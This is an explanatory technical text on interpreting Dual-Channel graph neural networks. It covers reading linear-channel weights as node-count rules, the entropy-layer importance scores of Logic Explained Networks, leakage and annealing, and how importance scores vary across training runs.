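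### Keeping the number of weights small

A rule is readable only if most weights are negligible. To achieve this, Azzolin and colleagues normally used weight decay, which in its usual form adds a multiple of $\sum_i w_i^2$ to the training loss. For one experiment, described below, they used an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\sum_i |w_i|$.

Weight decay pulls a weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the pull weakens as the weight shrinks, and a feature that helps only slightly can keep a small weight indefinitely. An L1 penalty pulls with the same strength at any size, so a weight stays away from zero only if the feature improves the fit enough to offset the penalty.

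Weight decay does work well for features that never occur. TopoFeature has an input for blue nodes but contains no blue nodes, so fitting the data doesn't require that weight. In one trained model, it had fallen to about $4 \times 10^{-42}$.

### Turning weights into an inequality

The sigmoid gives at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least zero. For a task with two classes, the linear channel's answer is therefore "yes" whenever

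$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b \ge 0,$$

where $x_i$ is now the total of feature $i$ over all nodes. A temperature setting sharpens the outputs as training goes on, but it only divides the left-hand side by a positive number, so the inequality stays the same.

On RedBlueNodes, the ideal weights satisfy $w_{\text{red}} = -w_{\text{blue}}$ and $b = 0$, so the inequality reduces to $x_{\text{red}} \ge x_{\text{blue}}$. Azzolin and colleagues plotted the boundary between "yes" and "no" for two seeds of the DC-GNN built on SMGNN, and in both it separated the graphs by majority colour.

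Trained weights rarely match the ideal exactly, and small errors add up in large graphs. Suppose the weights are 1 for red and −1.01 for blue, with a bias of 0.5. A graph with 50 nodes of each colour gives 50 − 50.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is just enough for the correct answer. With 125 of each, the result is −0.75 and the answer is wrong. Reading the channel's rule as "at least as many red nodes as blue ones" rounds the weights, which is safe only up to a certain graph size.

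### The red-node rule in TopoFeature

The first seed of the DC-GNN with SMGNN on TopoFeature has a weight of 0.89 for red nodes and a bias of −1.3. Ignoring the other weights, the channel's answer is "yes" if

$$x_{\text{red}} \ge \frac{1.3}{0.89} \approx 1.46.$$

Node counts are whole numbers, so a threshold of 1.46 means "at least two red nodes", as intended. Any threshold above 1 and up to 2 gives the same rule. Before sharpening, the channel's output is about 0.40 for one red node and 0.62 for two. The inequality captures only whether the output is above or below 0.5, but the combining function may also use the exact value. This problem is known as leakage.

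Uncoloured nodes have a weight of −0.001 in this model. Azzolin and colleagues dropped it from the rule because it is so much smaller than the weight for red. But a graph may contain hundreds of uncoloured nodes, and their contributions add up. In a graph with $n$ nodes, the exact threshold is

$$x_{\text{red}} \ge \frac{-b - w_{\text{unc}}\,n}{w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{unc}}},$$

where $w_{\text{unc}}$ is the weight for uncoloured nodes. The appendix gives the weights for two seeds, which is enough to calculate the threshold at the largest training size (80 nodes) and at the largest size in the shifted test set (250 nodes):

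| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for red nodes | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weight for uncoloured nodes | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Bias | −1.3 | −1.09 |
| Threshold without uncoloured nodes | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| Threshold in a graph of 80 nodes | 1.55 | 1.36 |
| Threshold in a graph of 250 nodes | 1.74 | 1.72 |

The small weight raises the threshold as graphs grow, but in both models the threshold is still below 2 at 250 nodes, so the rule remains "at least two red nodes". The channel would wrongly reject a graph with two red nodes only if it also had more than 480 uncoloured nodes for seed 1, or more than 375 for seed 2.

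To decide whether we can leave out a weight, we therefore need to multiply it by the largest total that its feature can reach and compare the result with how close the inequality comes to zero, rather than look at the weight's size alone. We can test the shortened rule by running it and the full linear channel on the same graphs, including some as large as the model will ever receive, and counting the disagreements.

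Averaging thresholds over seeds can hide a model with a different rule. Azzolin and colleagues report an average threshold of 1.23 ± 0.17 for TopoFeature over ten seeds, which they read as "at least two red nodes". That is right for the average, but one seed with a threshold of 0.95 would have a different rule and hardly change the mean. It is safer to turn each seed's weights into a rule first and then count how many seeds share each rule.

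### A node-count rule for AIDS

Real datasets usually have no known rule to compare with, but the AIDS dataset is an exception. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) found that node count alone classifies its molecules with over 99% accuracy, if those with more than 12 nodes are assigned to class 0 and all others to class 1.

Pluska and colleagues found the rule by distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one. They used a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to reproduce one layer of a trained GNN. The trees can test conditions such as whether a node has more than two red neighbours. For AIDS, the result was tiny, with a first tree that marked every node and a second that tested whether more than 12 nodes were marked. They point out that a rule like this is hard to express as a subgraph.

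A distilled rule can describe the dataset very well without fully describing the GNN it came from. The original GNN was only 92% accurate, while the trees trained on its outputs reached 99%, and the two models gave the same answer for only 92% of the molecules. In a DC-GNN, the linear rule is part of the computation, so the full set of weights describes the linear channel's output exactly. It is still uncertain whether the combining function uses that output.

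It is hard to see why activity against HIV should change at 12 atoms, so the size rule probably reflects how the dataset's makers chose the molecules. A user would want to know that before applying the model to new molecules.

Plain GSAT reached a perfect F1 score on AIDS with one seed, and Azzolin and colleagues think it had probably learned to count nodes. But neither its edge scores nor the several explanation subgraphs they plotted showed clearly which rule the model was using.

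### Making the count visible with a constant feature

The linear channel did not produce a readable rule for AIDS at first either. Even with weight decay, it had non-negligible weights on many atom types. This is roughly what a node-count rule would look like with these features. Each node has a 1 for its own atom type and 0 elsewhere, so the number of nodes is the sum of all the atom-type totals:

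$$n = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{38}.$$

To count nodes, the channel has to give about the same weight to every common atom type. A reader who sees similar weights for carbon, oxygen and so on may not realise that together they amount to a node count.

The extra feature from the AIDS experiment described earlier solves this. It has the value 1 on every node, so its total is the number of nodes, whereas the bias adds the same constant to every graph regardless of size. Azzolin and colleagues call the dataset with this feature added AIDSC1.

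The new constant feature adds no information to the channel, but it lets a single weight replace many, and the L1 penalty pushes the model towards that solution. Suppose a count needs a total weight of −0.3 per node, and only three atom types are common. Weight decay alone would put −0.225 on the constant feature and −0.075 on each of the three types, because that minimises the sum of squares. An L1 penalty is lowest when the constant feature has the whole −0.3 and the atom types have none.

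The penalties in this experiment were strong, with an L1 penalty of 0.01 on the linear model and weight decay of 0.1 on the SE-GNN. GIN reached an F1 score of 85 ± 5. The other results were:

| SE-GNN | F1 alone | F1 in a DC-GNN | Average linear rule | Seeds left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | 68 ± 6 | 99 ± 2 | at most 12.66 ± 0.18 nodes | 1 of 10 |
| GSAT | 70 ± 6 | 99 ± 2 | at most 13.64 ± 1.41 nodes | 2 of 10 |
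| SMGNN | 68 ± 6 | 99 ± 2 | at most 13.89 ± 3.07 nodes | 1 of 10 |

In whole numbers, the average rules are "at most 12 nodes" for GISST and "at most 13 nodes" for the other two. These are very close to the rule that Pluska and colleagues had found by a different method, which is good evidence that the linear channel can find a real pattern that nobody specified in advance.

The seeds in the last column are the 4 of 30 training runs in which the model did not rely mainly on the linear channel. Leaving them out is reasonable for the rules, since the weights of an unused channel mean little. It is less reasonable for the F1 scores, because someone who trains one model doesn't know in advance whether it will rely mainly on the linear channel.

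The strong penalty on the graph channel probably also pushed joint training toward the linear channel, so we can't tell from this experiment how often training would select the linear channel if the graph channel could use its full capacity.

### One outlier and several rounded rules

The appendix lists the weights of all nine seeds in the average for the DC-GNN with SMGNN. Azzolin and colleagues calculated each threshold by dividing the bias by the weight of the constant feature and reversing the sign. Six of the nine thresholds lie between 12.0 and 12.6. The other three are 13.73, 15.07 and 22.18 (seed 5).

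At first glance, seed 5 seems to have learned a very different rule. But its weights show that it also uses atom types. The constant feature has a weight of −0.20, and the first three atom types have weights of −0.17, −0.20 and −0.13. A node of the first type therefore contributes −0.37 in total, not −0.20. With a bias of 4.48, the threshold for a molecule made only of such nodes is

$$\frac{4.48}{0.17 + 0.20} \approx 12.1.$$

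For molecules made only of the second or third type, the thresholds are about 11.2 and 13.6. So the seed 5 model learned nearly the same rule as the others, but spread it over four weights. The figure of 22 comes from ignoring three of those weights. Without seed 5, the average threshold falls from 13.89 to 12.85.

Seed 5 also has a higher L1 penalty than necessary. The absolute values of its four large weights add up to 0.70, but a constant feature with a weight of about −0.37 would have almost the same effect alone. More training or a stronger penalty might have moved the whole rule onto that feature.

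The rules from the neater seeds also need careful reading. Seed 4 has a threshold of 12.04, which suggests "at most 12 nodes", but it also has a weight of −0.0097 on the first atom type. In a molecule with 12 nodes of that type, these weights contribute about −0.12, while the rest of the inequality is only about 0.01 above zero. The channel therefore outputs "no", and the real rule for such molecules is "at most 11 nodes". The difference affects few predictions, given the F1 score of 99, but even a weight of 0.01 can move a whole-number threshold.

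### Signs that the linear channel is not readable

The most obvious sign of an unreadable rule is a long list of weights of similar size. There is no fixed cutoff, but few people can predict the answer for a new graph when the rule has more than a handful of terms. A stronger L1 penalty may help, if accuracy holds up. A single total may also be able to replace several features, as the node count did for the AIDS dataset.

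Correlated features are harder to notice. In AIDSC1, we can add any number $\delta$ to all 38 atom-type weights and subtract it from the weight of the constant feature, and the output does not change for any graph:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{38} (w_i + \delta)\,x_i + (w_{\text{const}} - \delta)\,n = \sum_{i=1}^{38} w_i x_i + w_{\text{const}}\,n.$$

A single atom-type weight therefore has no fixed meaning in this model, although the total effect of adding an atom does. A feature's weight can even have the wrong sign if a related feature compensates for it. A typical sign of this problem is that the weights differ widely between seeds while the linear outputs agree. Merging the related features or removing one of them usually makes the rule easier to interpret.

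Features on different scales cause a third problem, because a weight depends on the unit of its feature. Suppose one feature is an atom's mass, with 12 for carbon, and another marks charged atoms with a 1. In a molecule with ten carbon atoms, a weight of 0.02 on mass contributes 2.4, while a weight of 0.5 on charge contributes 0.5 per charged atom. Someone who compares only the weights would drop the wrong feature. The penalties have the same bias, since they depend only on the weights.

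The usual remedy is to subtract from each feature total $x_i$ its average $\mu_i$ over the training graphs and divide by its standard deviation $s_i$. The trained weights $\tilde w_i$ then show how much a typical variation in each feature matters. To state the rule in the original units, we convert them back:

$$w_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{s_i}, \qquad b = \tilde b - \sum_i \frac{\tilde w_i\,\mu_i}{s_i}.$$

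Finally, a short rule is useful only if people can interpret its features. In Graph-SST2, a word's features are the entries of a word embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model learned and nobody can interpret individually. The rule "entry 212 plus twice entry 40 is at least 3" would be sparse, but it would not explain why a sentence counts as positive. Graph-SST2 is one of the two real datasets on which most of the trained DC-GNNs relied on the linear channel, so high importance for that channel does not guarantee a readable rule.

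## Joining the channels and computing their importance

Any small neural network could turn the two channels' outputs into a prediction. Azzolin and colleagues wanted one that also shows how much it uses each input, so they built on the Logic Explained Network (LEN).

A LEN is a small neural network in which each input stands for a property that people can name. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version that DC-GNNs extend. In one task, the network had to identify a bird's species from 108 visual attributes, such as wing colour. During training, the first layer, called the entropy layer, encourages the network to use only a few inputs. After training, a short procedure rounds the inputs and outputs to 0 or 1, lists which combinations of inputs lead to which answer, and turns the list into a logical formula. On four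 datasets, these networks were at most 0.15 percentage points less accurate than ordinary neural networks.

In a DC-GNN, the outputs of the two channels replace the bird attributes. An ideal formula for TopoFeature would be "the graph channel outputs yes and the linear channel outputs yes". Azzolin and colleagues report the entropy layer's importance scores rather than such formulas.

### From weights to importance scores

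The combining function has three layers, and the entropy layer comes first. A weight connects each channel output to each hidden unit, one of the intermediate values that the layer computes. RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature use 20 hidden units. The layer then works in five steps:

1. For each input $j$, add up the absolute values of all weights that leave it. The result is the norm $\gamma_j = \lVert W_j \rVert_1$.
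2. Turn the norms into scores that sum to 1 with the softmax function, $\alpha_j = e^{\gamma_j/\tau} / \sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}$. These scores are the channel importance. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed setting, and a lower value makes the scores more unequal.
3. Divide every score by the largest one, $\tilde\alpha_j = \alpha_j / \max_l \alpha_l$.
4. Multiply each input $c_j$ by its rescaled score, $\tilde c_j = \tilde\alpha_j\, c_j$.
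5. Compute the hidden units from the result, $h = W\tilde c$. Barbiero and colleagues also add a bias here, which Azzolin and colleagues leave out.

The third step, rescaling, matters most when there are many inputs. With a hundred equally important inputs, every $\alpha_j$ would be 0.01, and multiplying by it would shrink each input to a hundredth of its original value. After rescaling, the most important input passes through unchanged, and less important inputs shrink relative to it.

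The first three steps use only the weights, not the input graph, so once training ends the importance scores are the same for every graph. If the linear channel outputs 0.99 for one graph and 0.02 for another, both graphs have the same scores, although the channel adds a lot to the hidden units for the first and almost nothing for the second.

### Two worked examples

Azzolin and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.6. Suppose the weights leaving the graph channel have a norm of 1.0 and those leaving the linear channel have a norm of 3.3. Then $e^{1.0/0.6} \approx 5.3$ and $e^{3.3/0.6} \approx 244.7$, so the graph channel's importance is $5.3/250 \approx 0.02$. If the linear channel's norm is 1.5 instead, its exponential falls to about 12.2 and the graph channel's importance rises to $5.3/17.5 \approx 0.30$.

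| | Norms 1.0 and 3.3 | Norms 1.0 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (graph, linear) | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Multiplier after rescaling (graph, linear) | 0.02, 1 | 0.43, 1 |
| Effective norm (graph, linear) | 0.02, 3.3 | 0.43, 1.5 |
| Graph channel's share of effective norm | 0.007 | 0.22 |

A channel's effective norm is the total weight applied to its output, calculated as the original norm times the multiplier. In the second example, the graph channel has $0.43/(0.43 + 1.5) \approx 0.22$ of this weight, less than its importance score of 0.30. The weaker of two channels always has a smaller share than its importance score, because its small weights reduce its share twice, once through the multiplier and once directly.

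A small multiplier can also leave a channel undertrained during joint training, because it weakens the error signal that reaches the channel. In the first example, the graph channel's error signal is about 46 times weaker than it would be with a multiplier of 1.

Barbiero and colleagues include an input in their formulas only if its multiplier is at least 0.5. With two channels, a channel therefore needs an importance of at least one third. The graph channel in the second example would be left out of the formula despite its score of 0.30.

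### What else changes the score

For two channels, the formula for $\alpha$ simplifies to

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{linear}}}{\alpha_{\text{graph}}} = e^{(\gamma_{\text{linear}} - \gamma_{\text{graph}})/\tau},$$

so the scores depend only on the difference between the norms. Norms of 10.0 and 10.5 also give 0.30 and 0.70, although the two channels have nearly the same total weight. On the other hand, doubling the norms in the second example to 2.0 and 3.0 leaves their ratio unchanged but lowers the graph channel's importance from 0.30 to 0.16.

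The size of the layer also affects the scores, because each norm is a sum over all hidden units. A score of 0.98 requires the norms to differ by about 2.3. With 20 hidden units, that is an average difference of 0.12 per weight. Azzolin and colleagues used 350 hidden units for MNIST75sp, so an average difference of 0.007 per weight would be enough for one input's norm to exceed another's by the same amount. Even random starting weights can produce unequal scores. If each channel's 20 weights start at random values between −0.5 and 0.5, the norms typically differ by 0.9, which gives scores of about 0.18 and 0.82 before any training.

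The temperature has a similar effect. For norms of 1.0 and 1.5, the graph channel's importance is 0.16 at $\tau = 0.3$, 0.30 at $\tau = 0.6$ and 0.48 at $\tau = 5$. A model trained at a different temperature would probably have different norms too, but we still can't compare scores from two models without checking that they use the same $\tau$.

Two combining functions can make the same predictions and still have different importance scores. Barbiero and colleagues use the ReLU function in the hidden units, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so shrinking its input to a third shrinks its output to a third. Scaling down each channel's weights in the second example, so that the norms are 0.228 and 0.5 instead of 1.0 and 1.5, raises the graph channel's multiplier from 0.43 to about 0.64. Both effective norms are then a third of what they were. Tripling the weights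 in the next layer restores every prediction, but the graph channel's importance is now 0.39 instead of 0.30. A difference of this size between two trained models may therefore be meaningless. Scores near 0 or 1 are more robust, since no modest change of scale would turn 0.02 into 0.5.

### The entropy penalty

The layer gets its name from a penalty that Barbiero and colleagues add to the training loss:

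$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\alpha), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j.$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is highest when all inputs are equally important and falls to zero when one input has all the importance. For two channels, it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.61 for scores of 0.30 and 0.70, and 0.10 for scores of 0.02 and 0.98. The penalty therefore favours models that rely on one channel.

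The entropy penalty does not favor the readable channel, since scores of 0.98 for the graph channel and 0.02 for the linear one have the same entropy as the reverse. At an exact tie, the penalty pushes the scores in neither direction. Otherwise, it increases the lead of whichever channel is ahead. If both channels can solve a task, as on RedBlueNodes, the penalty pushes the model toward relying on one, but the rest of training determines which.

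The penalty is also very weak at the usual settings. Barbiero and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$. Even at $10^{-3}$, going from an even split to a single channel lowers the loss by only 0.0007, which a tiny drop in accuracy would outweigh. On a task that needs both channels, such as TopoFeature, the classification error should easily keep both in use.

A small experiment by Barbiero and colleagues shows why they did not penalise the sum of the norms. They trained a network on four yes-or-no features $x_1$ to $x_4$. One of the labels, $y$, was positive if exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 1. With an L1 penalty on the weights, the entropy layer still gave $x_3$ a rescaled score of about 0.99 for $y$. With the entropy penalty, the layer discarded the inputs that $y$ did not depend on.

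In Barbiero and colleagues' eight rows of training data, $y$ is 0 whenever $x_3$ is 1. So $x_3$ carries some information about $y$, although they describe it as uncorrelated with the label. A network that has $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't need that information. This makes the experiment more relevant to DC-GNNs, because two channels trained on the same labels usually overlap in the same way. An input can get a high score even if the model could do without it, and whether it gets one may depend on the penalty.

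For that reason it would be useful to know the value of $\lambda$ in the DC-GNN experiments, but Azzolin and colleagues do not give it. Their code may use PyTorch Explain, the software library of Barbiero and colleagues, or its defaults. Azzolin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which is the default listed on the library's *Logic layers* documentation page, whereas Barbiero and colleagues used 0.7 or 5 in their main experiments. The example in PyTorch Explain's *LENs tutorial* sets $\lambda$ to 0.00001, but it is for a toy problem, and the DC-GNN experiments may well have used a different value.

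The exact values of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ might not matter much. On a dataset of political systems with 82 inputs, Barbiero and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and $\tau$ from 4 to 6. The accuracy of the network stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%, and the accuracy of the extracted formulas between 85.5% and 90.2%. However, they did not report how the importance scores changed, and the result may not carry over to a DC-GNN, which has only two inputs that may both predict the label well.

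### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the combining function uses a channel's exact output as well as its yes-or-no answer. The linear channel's rule then no longer describes what the channel contributes. In the first TopoFeature seed, the linear channel has a weight of 0.89 for red nodes and a bias of −1.3. If we ignore uncoloured nodes, it outputs 0.62 for two red nodes and 0.80 for three before any sharpening, so its rule is "at least two red nodes". If the combining function needed an output of at least 0.7 from this channel to predict the positive class, the whole model would require three red nodes, and someone who read the linear weights would report the wrong rule.

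Leakage can also hide a poor rule. A linear channel with the rule "at least one red node" still gives a higher output for two red nodes than for one. The combining function can learn to tell these outputs apart and predict correctly, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the rule is right. Similarly, the graph channel's confidence could carry information about the number of red nodes as well as the cycle.

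Rounding both outputs to 0 or 1 before the combining function receives them removes leakage completely, but it makes training difficult. A small change to a weight usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no information about which direction to adjust the weight.

Azzolin and colleagues instead sharpen the outputs gradually, a technique known as annealing. They divide the input of the sigmoid by a second temperature $T$ and lower $T$ linearly from 1 to 0.3 during training:

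$$\text{output} = \sigma(z/T),$$

where $z$ is the channel's raw value, for the linear channel the weighted sum plus the bias. This temperature is separate from the $\tau$ in the importance formula, which stays at 0.6. For two red nodes, $z = 2 \cdot 0.89 - 1.3 = 0.48$. At $T = 0.3$, this becomes $0.48/0.3 = 1.6$, and the output rises from 0.62 to 0.83. The table shows the same calculation for other counts.

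| Red nodes | Raw value $z$ | Output at $T = 1$ | Output at $T = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.26 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Annealing widens the gap between one red node and two from 0.22 to 0.63. Any cutoff inside that gap implements the rule "at least two red nodes", so the combining function is now much more likely to implement it. Three and four red nodes also become almost impossible to distinguish. Annealing therefore reduces leakage, but it doesn't rule it out, because the gap between two and three red nodes barely changes, from 0.18 to 0.16, and a combining function with a cutoff of 0.9 would still require three.

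Training can also undo the sharpening. If the linear weights and the bias shrink to 30% of their size, $z/T$ at the final temperature equals the original $z$ at $T = 1$, and the outputs are as soft as before. Weight decay encourages this shrinkage, although the classification error may well have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

We can check whether the exact confidences matter by rounding both channel outputs to 0 or 1 after training, running the combining function on the rounded values, and counting how many predictions change. If none do, the exact confidences made no difference on the graphs tested.

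### Seven combining functions on TopoFeature

Azzolin and colleagues compared their annealed LEN with six alternatives, using SMGNN as the graph channel and TopoFeature as the task. Here $A$ is the output of the graph channel and $B$ that of the linear channel:

- Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two outputs, $\min(A, B)$.
- Product logic multiplies them, $A \cdot B$.
- The linear combination computes a weighted sum of $A$ and $B$.
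- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary small neural network with three layers of weights.
- The plain LEN has an entropy layer but no annealing.
- The straight-through LEN uses rounded outputs to make predictions, but calculates the training signal as if they had not been rounded.
- The annealed LEN is the version that all the other DC-GNN experiments use.

The last column gives the linear channel's threshold for the number of red nodes, which should be above 1 and at most 2.

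| Combining function | Accuracy (%) | Score of graph channel | Score of linear channel | Red-node threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 96 ± 3 | – | – | – |
| Product | 96 ± 4 | – | – | – |
| Linear | 79 ± 11 | −1.22 ± 1.65 | 1.77 ± 0.92 | 0.24 ± 1.01 |
| MLP | 99 ± 2 | – | – | – |
| Plain LEN | 95 ± 5 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.38 ± 0.42 | 0.17 ± 1.47 |
| Straight-through LEN | 65 ± 7 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.96 |
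| Annealed LEN | 100 ± 0 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 1.23 ± 0.17 |

The comparison between the plain and the annealed LEN is the most informative because they differ only in annealing. Accuracy rises from 95% to 100% with annealing, a gain about the size of the plain LEN's spread. The effect on the rule is much clearer. Without annealing, the thresholds one spread below and above the average are −1.30 and 1.64, so the rules range from "always yes" to "at least two red nodes". With annealing, they are 1.06 and 1.40, and every threshold between them means "at least two red nodes". The plain LEN was still mostly accurate, as we would expect if its combining function used the exact confidences to make up for poor linear rules.

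The plain LEN's importance scores were unstable too. Their reported standard deviation is 0.42, close to the maximum of about 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.62. Most runs must therefore have given nearly all the importance to one channel, which was the graph channel in some runs and the linear channel in others. Hardly any single model had the balanced split that the averages of 0.62 and 0.38 suggest.

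The straight-through LEN rules out leakage but reached only 65% accuracy. It gave almost all the importance to the linear channel, which cannot detect the cycle. Azzolin and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of rounding because it makes the training signal noisy, and this result supports them, at least for this task.

A more basic problem with the linear combination is that the formula Azzolin and colleagues give for it has no constant term. If both channels gave yes-or-no answers and a positive sum meant "yes", each weight would have to be negative, because a "yes" from one channel alone must lead to a negative prediction. But then two "yes" answers would also give a negative sum. The model can only get around this by using exact confidences or by reversing what a channel's output means. The graph channel's average weight of −1.22 suggests that some runs reversed the meaning of its output.

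A weighted sum with a constant term would not have this problem. Ragno's *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* presents such a layer, TELL, which allows only non-negative weights and whose rule can be read directly from them. With yes-or-no inputs, for example, $5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.5 > 0$ means "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$". For two channels, $2A + 2B - 3 > 0$ would mean "both". The poor result for the linear combination is therefore not evidence against weighted sums in general.

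Azzolin and colleagues reject Gödel logic, product logic and the MLP because these do not show how the model combines the channels. This objection is fair for the MLP but less so for Gödel logic, which takes the minimum of the two outputs. The minimum is at least 0.5 exactly when both outputs are, so the final answer is "yes" if and only if both channels answer "yes". No leakage is possible, and the combination is easier to understand than any of the networks. Product logic lacks this property, since outputs of 0.6 and 0.7 multiply to 0.42, which turns two "yes" answers into a "no".

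The main drawback of Gödel logic is that it fixes the relation between the channels in advance. The minimum fits TopoFeature because that task requires both a cycle and enough red nodes. On RedBlueNodes, the graph channel would have to match the linear one or learn to output "yes" for every graph. Someone who knows that a task requires two conditions to hold together could reasonably prefer the minimum, even at 96% accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues do not list red-node thresholds for Gödel logic, so we don't know whether it also leads to better linear rules.

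The comparison supports the annealed LEN for one dataset and one SE-GNN. It includes no task where either channel alone is enough for a positive label, no task with more than two classes, and no final temperature other than 0.3. The annealed LEN's scores also need careful interpretation. In a model with exactly the average scores of 0.31 and 0.69, the graph channel's multiplier would be 0.45. The formula procedure of Barbiero and colleagues would then drop the graph channel and return only the condition on red nodes, even though solving the task requires detecting the cycle.

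### Scores for more than two classes

When there are more than two classes, the entropy layer of Barbiero and colleagues has a separate set of weights, called a head, for each class, and each head has its own importance scores. GOODMotif has three classes and six channel outputs, so this design would produce three sets of six scores. Azzolin and colleagues report a single set of six and do not explain how they obtained it. They may have averaged over the heads or used one head for all classes. Both methods give six numbers that sum to 1, so readers cannot infer the method from the published scores.

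The difference matters because an average can hide which channel a model relies on for each class. If a model recognises one class entirely through the graph channel and another entirely through the linear channel, averaging the two heads gives each channel an importance of 0.5. A model that uses both channels equally for both classes gets the same result. Anyone who trains a DC-GNN on several classes should therefore save every head's scores before combining them. Tasks with two classes avoid the problem only if the combining function has a single head, but the library's two-class example creates two heads.

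## Reading the scores across tasks and training runs

Azzolin and colleagues trained each DC-GNN ten times and published the average importance scores for the three synthetic tasks. Each two-class task has two scores, the graph channel's first, and GOODMotif has six, three for each channel.

| Task | DC-GNN with GSAT | DC-GNN with SMGNN | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | [0.02, 0.98] ± 0.05 | [0.05, 0.95] ± 0.10 | Rule |
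| TopoFeature | [0.47, 0.53] ± 0.27 | [0.31, 0.69] ± 0.11 | Both |
| GOODMotif, graph channel | 0.33 ± 0.33, 0.36 ± 0.36, 0.30 ± 0.29 | 0.27 ± 0.39, 0.19 ± 0.29, 0.53 ± 0.39 | Topo |
| GOODMotif, linear channel | 0.004, 0.0002, 0.0001 | 0.0001, 0.00003, 0.001 | |

The last column contains the labels that Azzolin and colleagues use in their main results. "Topo" stands for the graph channel and "Rule" for the linear channel. A channel counts as selected if its score is at least 0.1. All three labels match the intended answers.

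### A cut-off that depends on the number of classes

Because the scores sum to 1, the average score falls as the number of inputs grows. An even split gives each input 0.5 with two inputs and 0.17 with six. MNIST75sp has ten classes and therefore twenty inputs, so an even split gives each input 0.05. A ten-class model that used all its inputs equally would have no score above the cut-off, and neither channel would count as selected.

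The label can even name the wrong channel. Suppose each of the linear channel's ten outputs has a score of 0.09, while one of the graph channel's ten outputs has a score of 0.1 and the rest have 0. The linear channel then has 90% of the importance, but only the graph channel reaches the cut-off, so the label is "Topo".

This can happen only if the cut-off applies to single scores. Azzolin and colleagues don't say whether they applied it to single scores or to each channel's total. The choice makes no difference for GOODMotif, where the linear channel's three scores add up to less than 0.005. It could matter for MNIST75sp, for which they published the label "Topo" but no scores.

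Adding up each channel's scores first is safer because an even split between the channels is then always 0.5, however many classes there are. On GOODMotif, the graph channel's total is above 0.99 with both SE-GNNs.

A channel's scores should be added within each run before averaging across runs, because the spread of a total can't be calculated from the spreads of its parts alone. With GSAT on GOODMotif, each of the graph channel's scores has a spread of about 0.3, but their total can hardly have varied, because the linear channel's scores stayed close to 0 in every run and all the scores sum to 1. If the graph channel's scores had varied independently, their total would have had a spread of 0.57. Instead, the runs differed in which of the graph channel's outputs had the most importance.

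A channel's total importance still isn't an exact measure of its weight. Suppose the graph channel's three outputs have norms of 3, 1 and 1, and the linear channel's three outputs each have a norm of 1.67. Both channels have a total norm of 5, but at $\tau = 0.6$ the graph channel gets 0.77 of the importance, because softmax favours a single large norm over several medium ones.

The 0.1 cut-off is also arbitrary. Azzolin and colleagues call scores below it negligible without giving a reason. With two inputs, a channel with a score of 0.09 still passes about a tenth of its output to the hidden units, and later layers can amplify it. For their formulas, Barbiero and colleagues use a cut-off that adapts to the number of inputs, a multiplier of at least 0.5, but it would change SMGNN's label on TopoFeature from "Both" to "Rule". Such labels are useful as shorthand, but they depend too much on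 the cut-off to replace the scores.

### Opposite models behind one average

An average graph-channel score of 0.5 over two runs can mean that both models are balanced, with scores of 0.5 each, or that they rely on opposite channels, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

The spread helps to tell such cases apart, but it leaves many possibilities open. For GSAT on TopoFeature, the graph channel's average of 0.47 ± 0.27 would fit any of these sets of ten runs:

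| Possible scores of the graph channel | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs at 0.20 and five at 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Ten runs evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Three runs at 0.06 and seven at 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

In the first and third sets, no model is close to the even split implied by the average. The third set would also contain three models labeled "Rule", although a model with only a linear channel can't detect the cycle. Since the average accuracy was 100 ± 0, practically every run must have used its graph channel, whatever its score was.

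SMGNN's graph channel scored 0.31 ± 0.11 on TopoFeature, so the linear channel was ahead in at least eight of the ten runs. If the graph channel had scored 0.5 or more in three runs, the spread would be at least 0.12.

The same kind of calculation shows that the label "Rule" on RedBlueNodes doesn't fit every run. With SMGNN, the graph channel's average score is 0.05. If all ten scores were between 0 and 0.1, their standard deviation could be no more than about 0.05, but the published figure is 0.10. At least one run must have had a graph score above 0.1, so it would be labelled "Both". For example, one run at 0.35 and nine at about 0.017 would produce the published numbers. With GSAT, at least one run must also have scored above 0.1.

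The simplest solution is to list every run, with each channel's total next to the model's accuracy. Ten rows take up little space, and they let readers see whether the models agree and whether the unusual ones perform worse. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) does something similar for ordinary prediction models, giving each good model its own vector of reliances on each feature instead of using a single vector for all of them.

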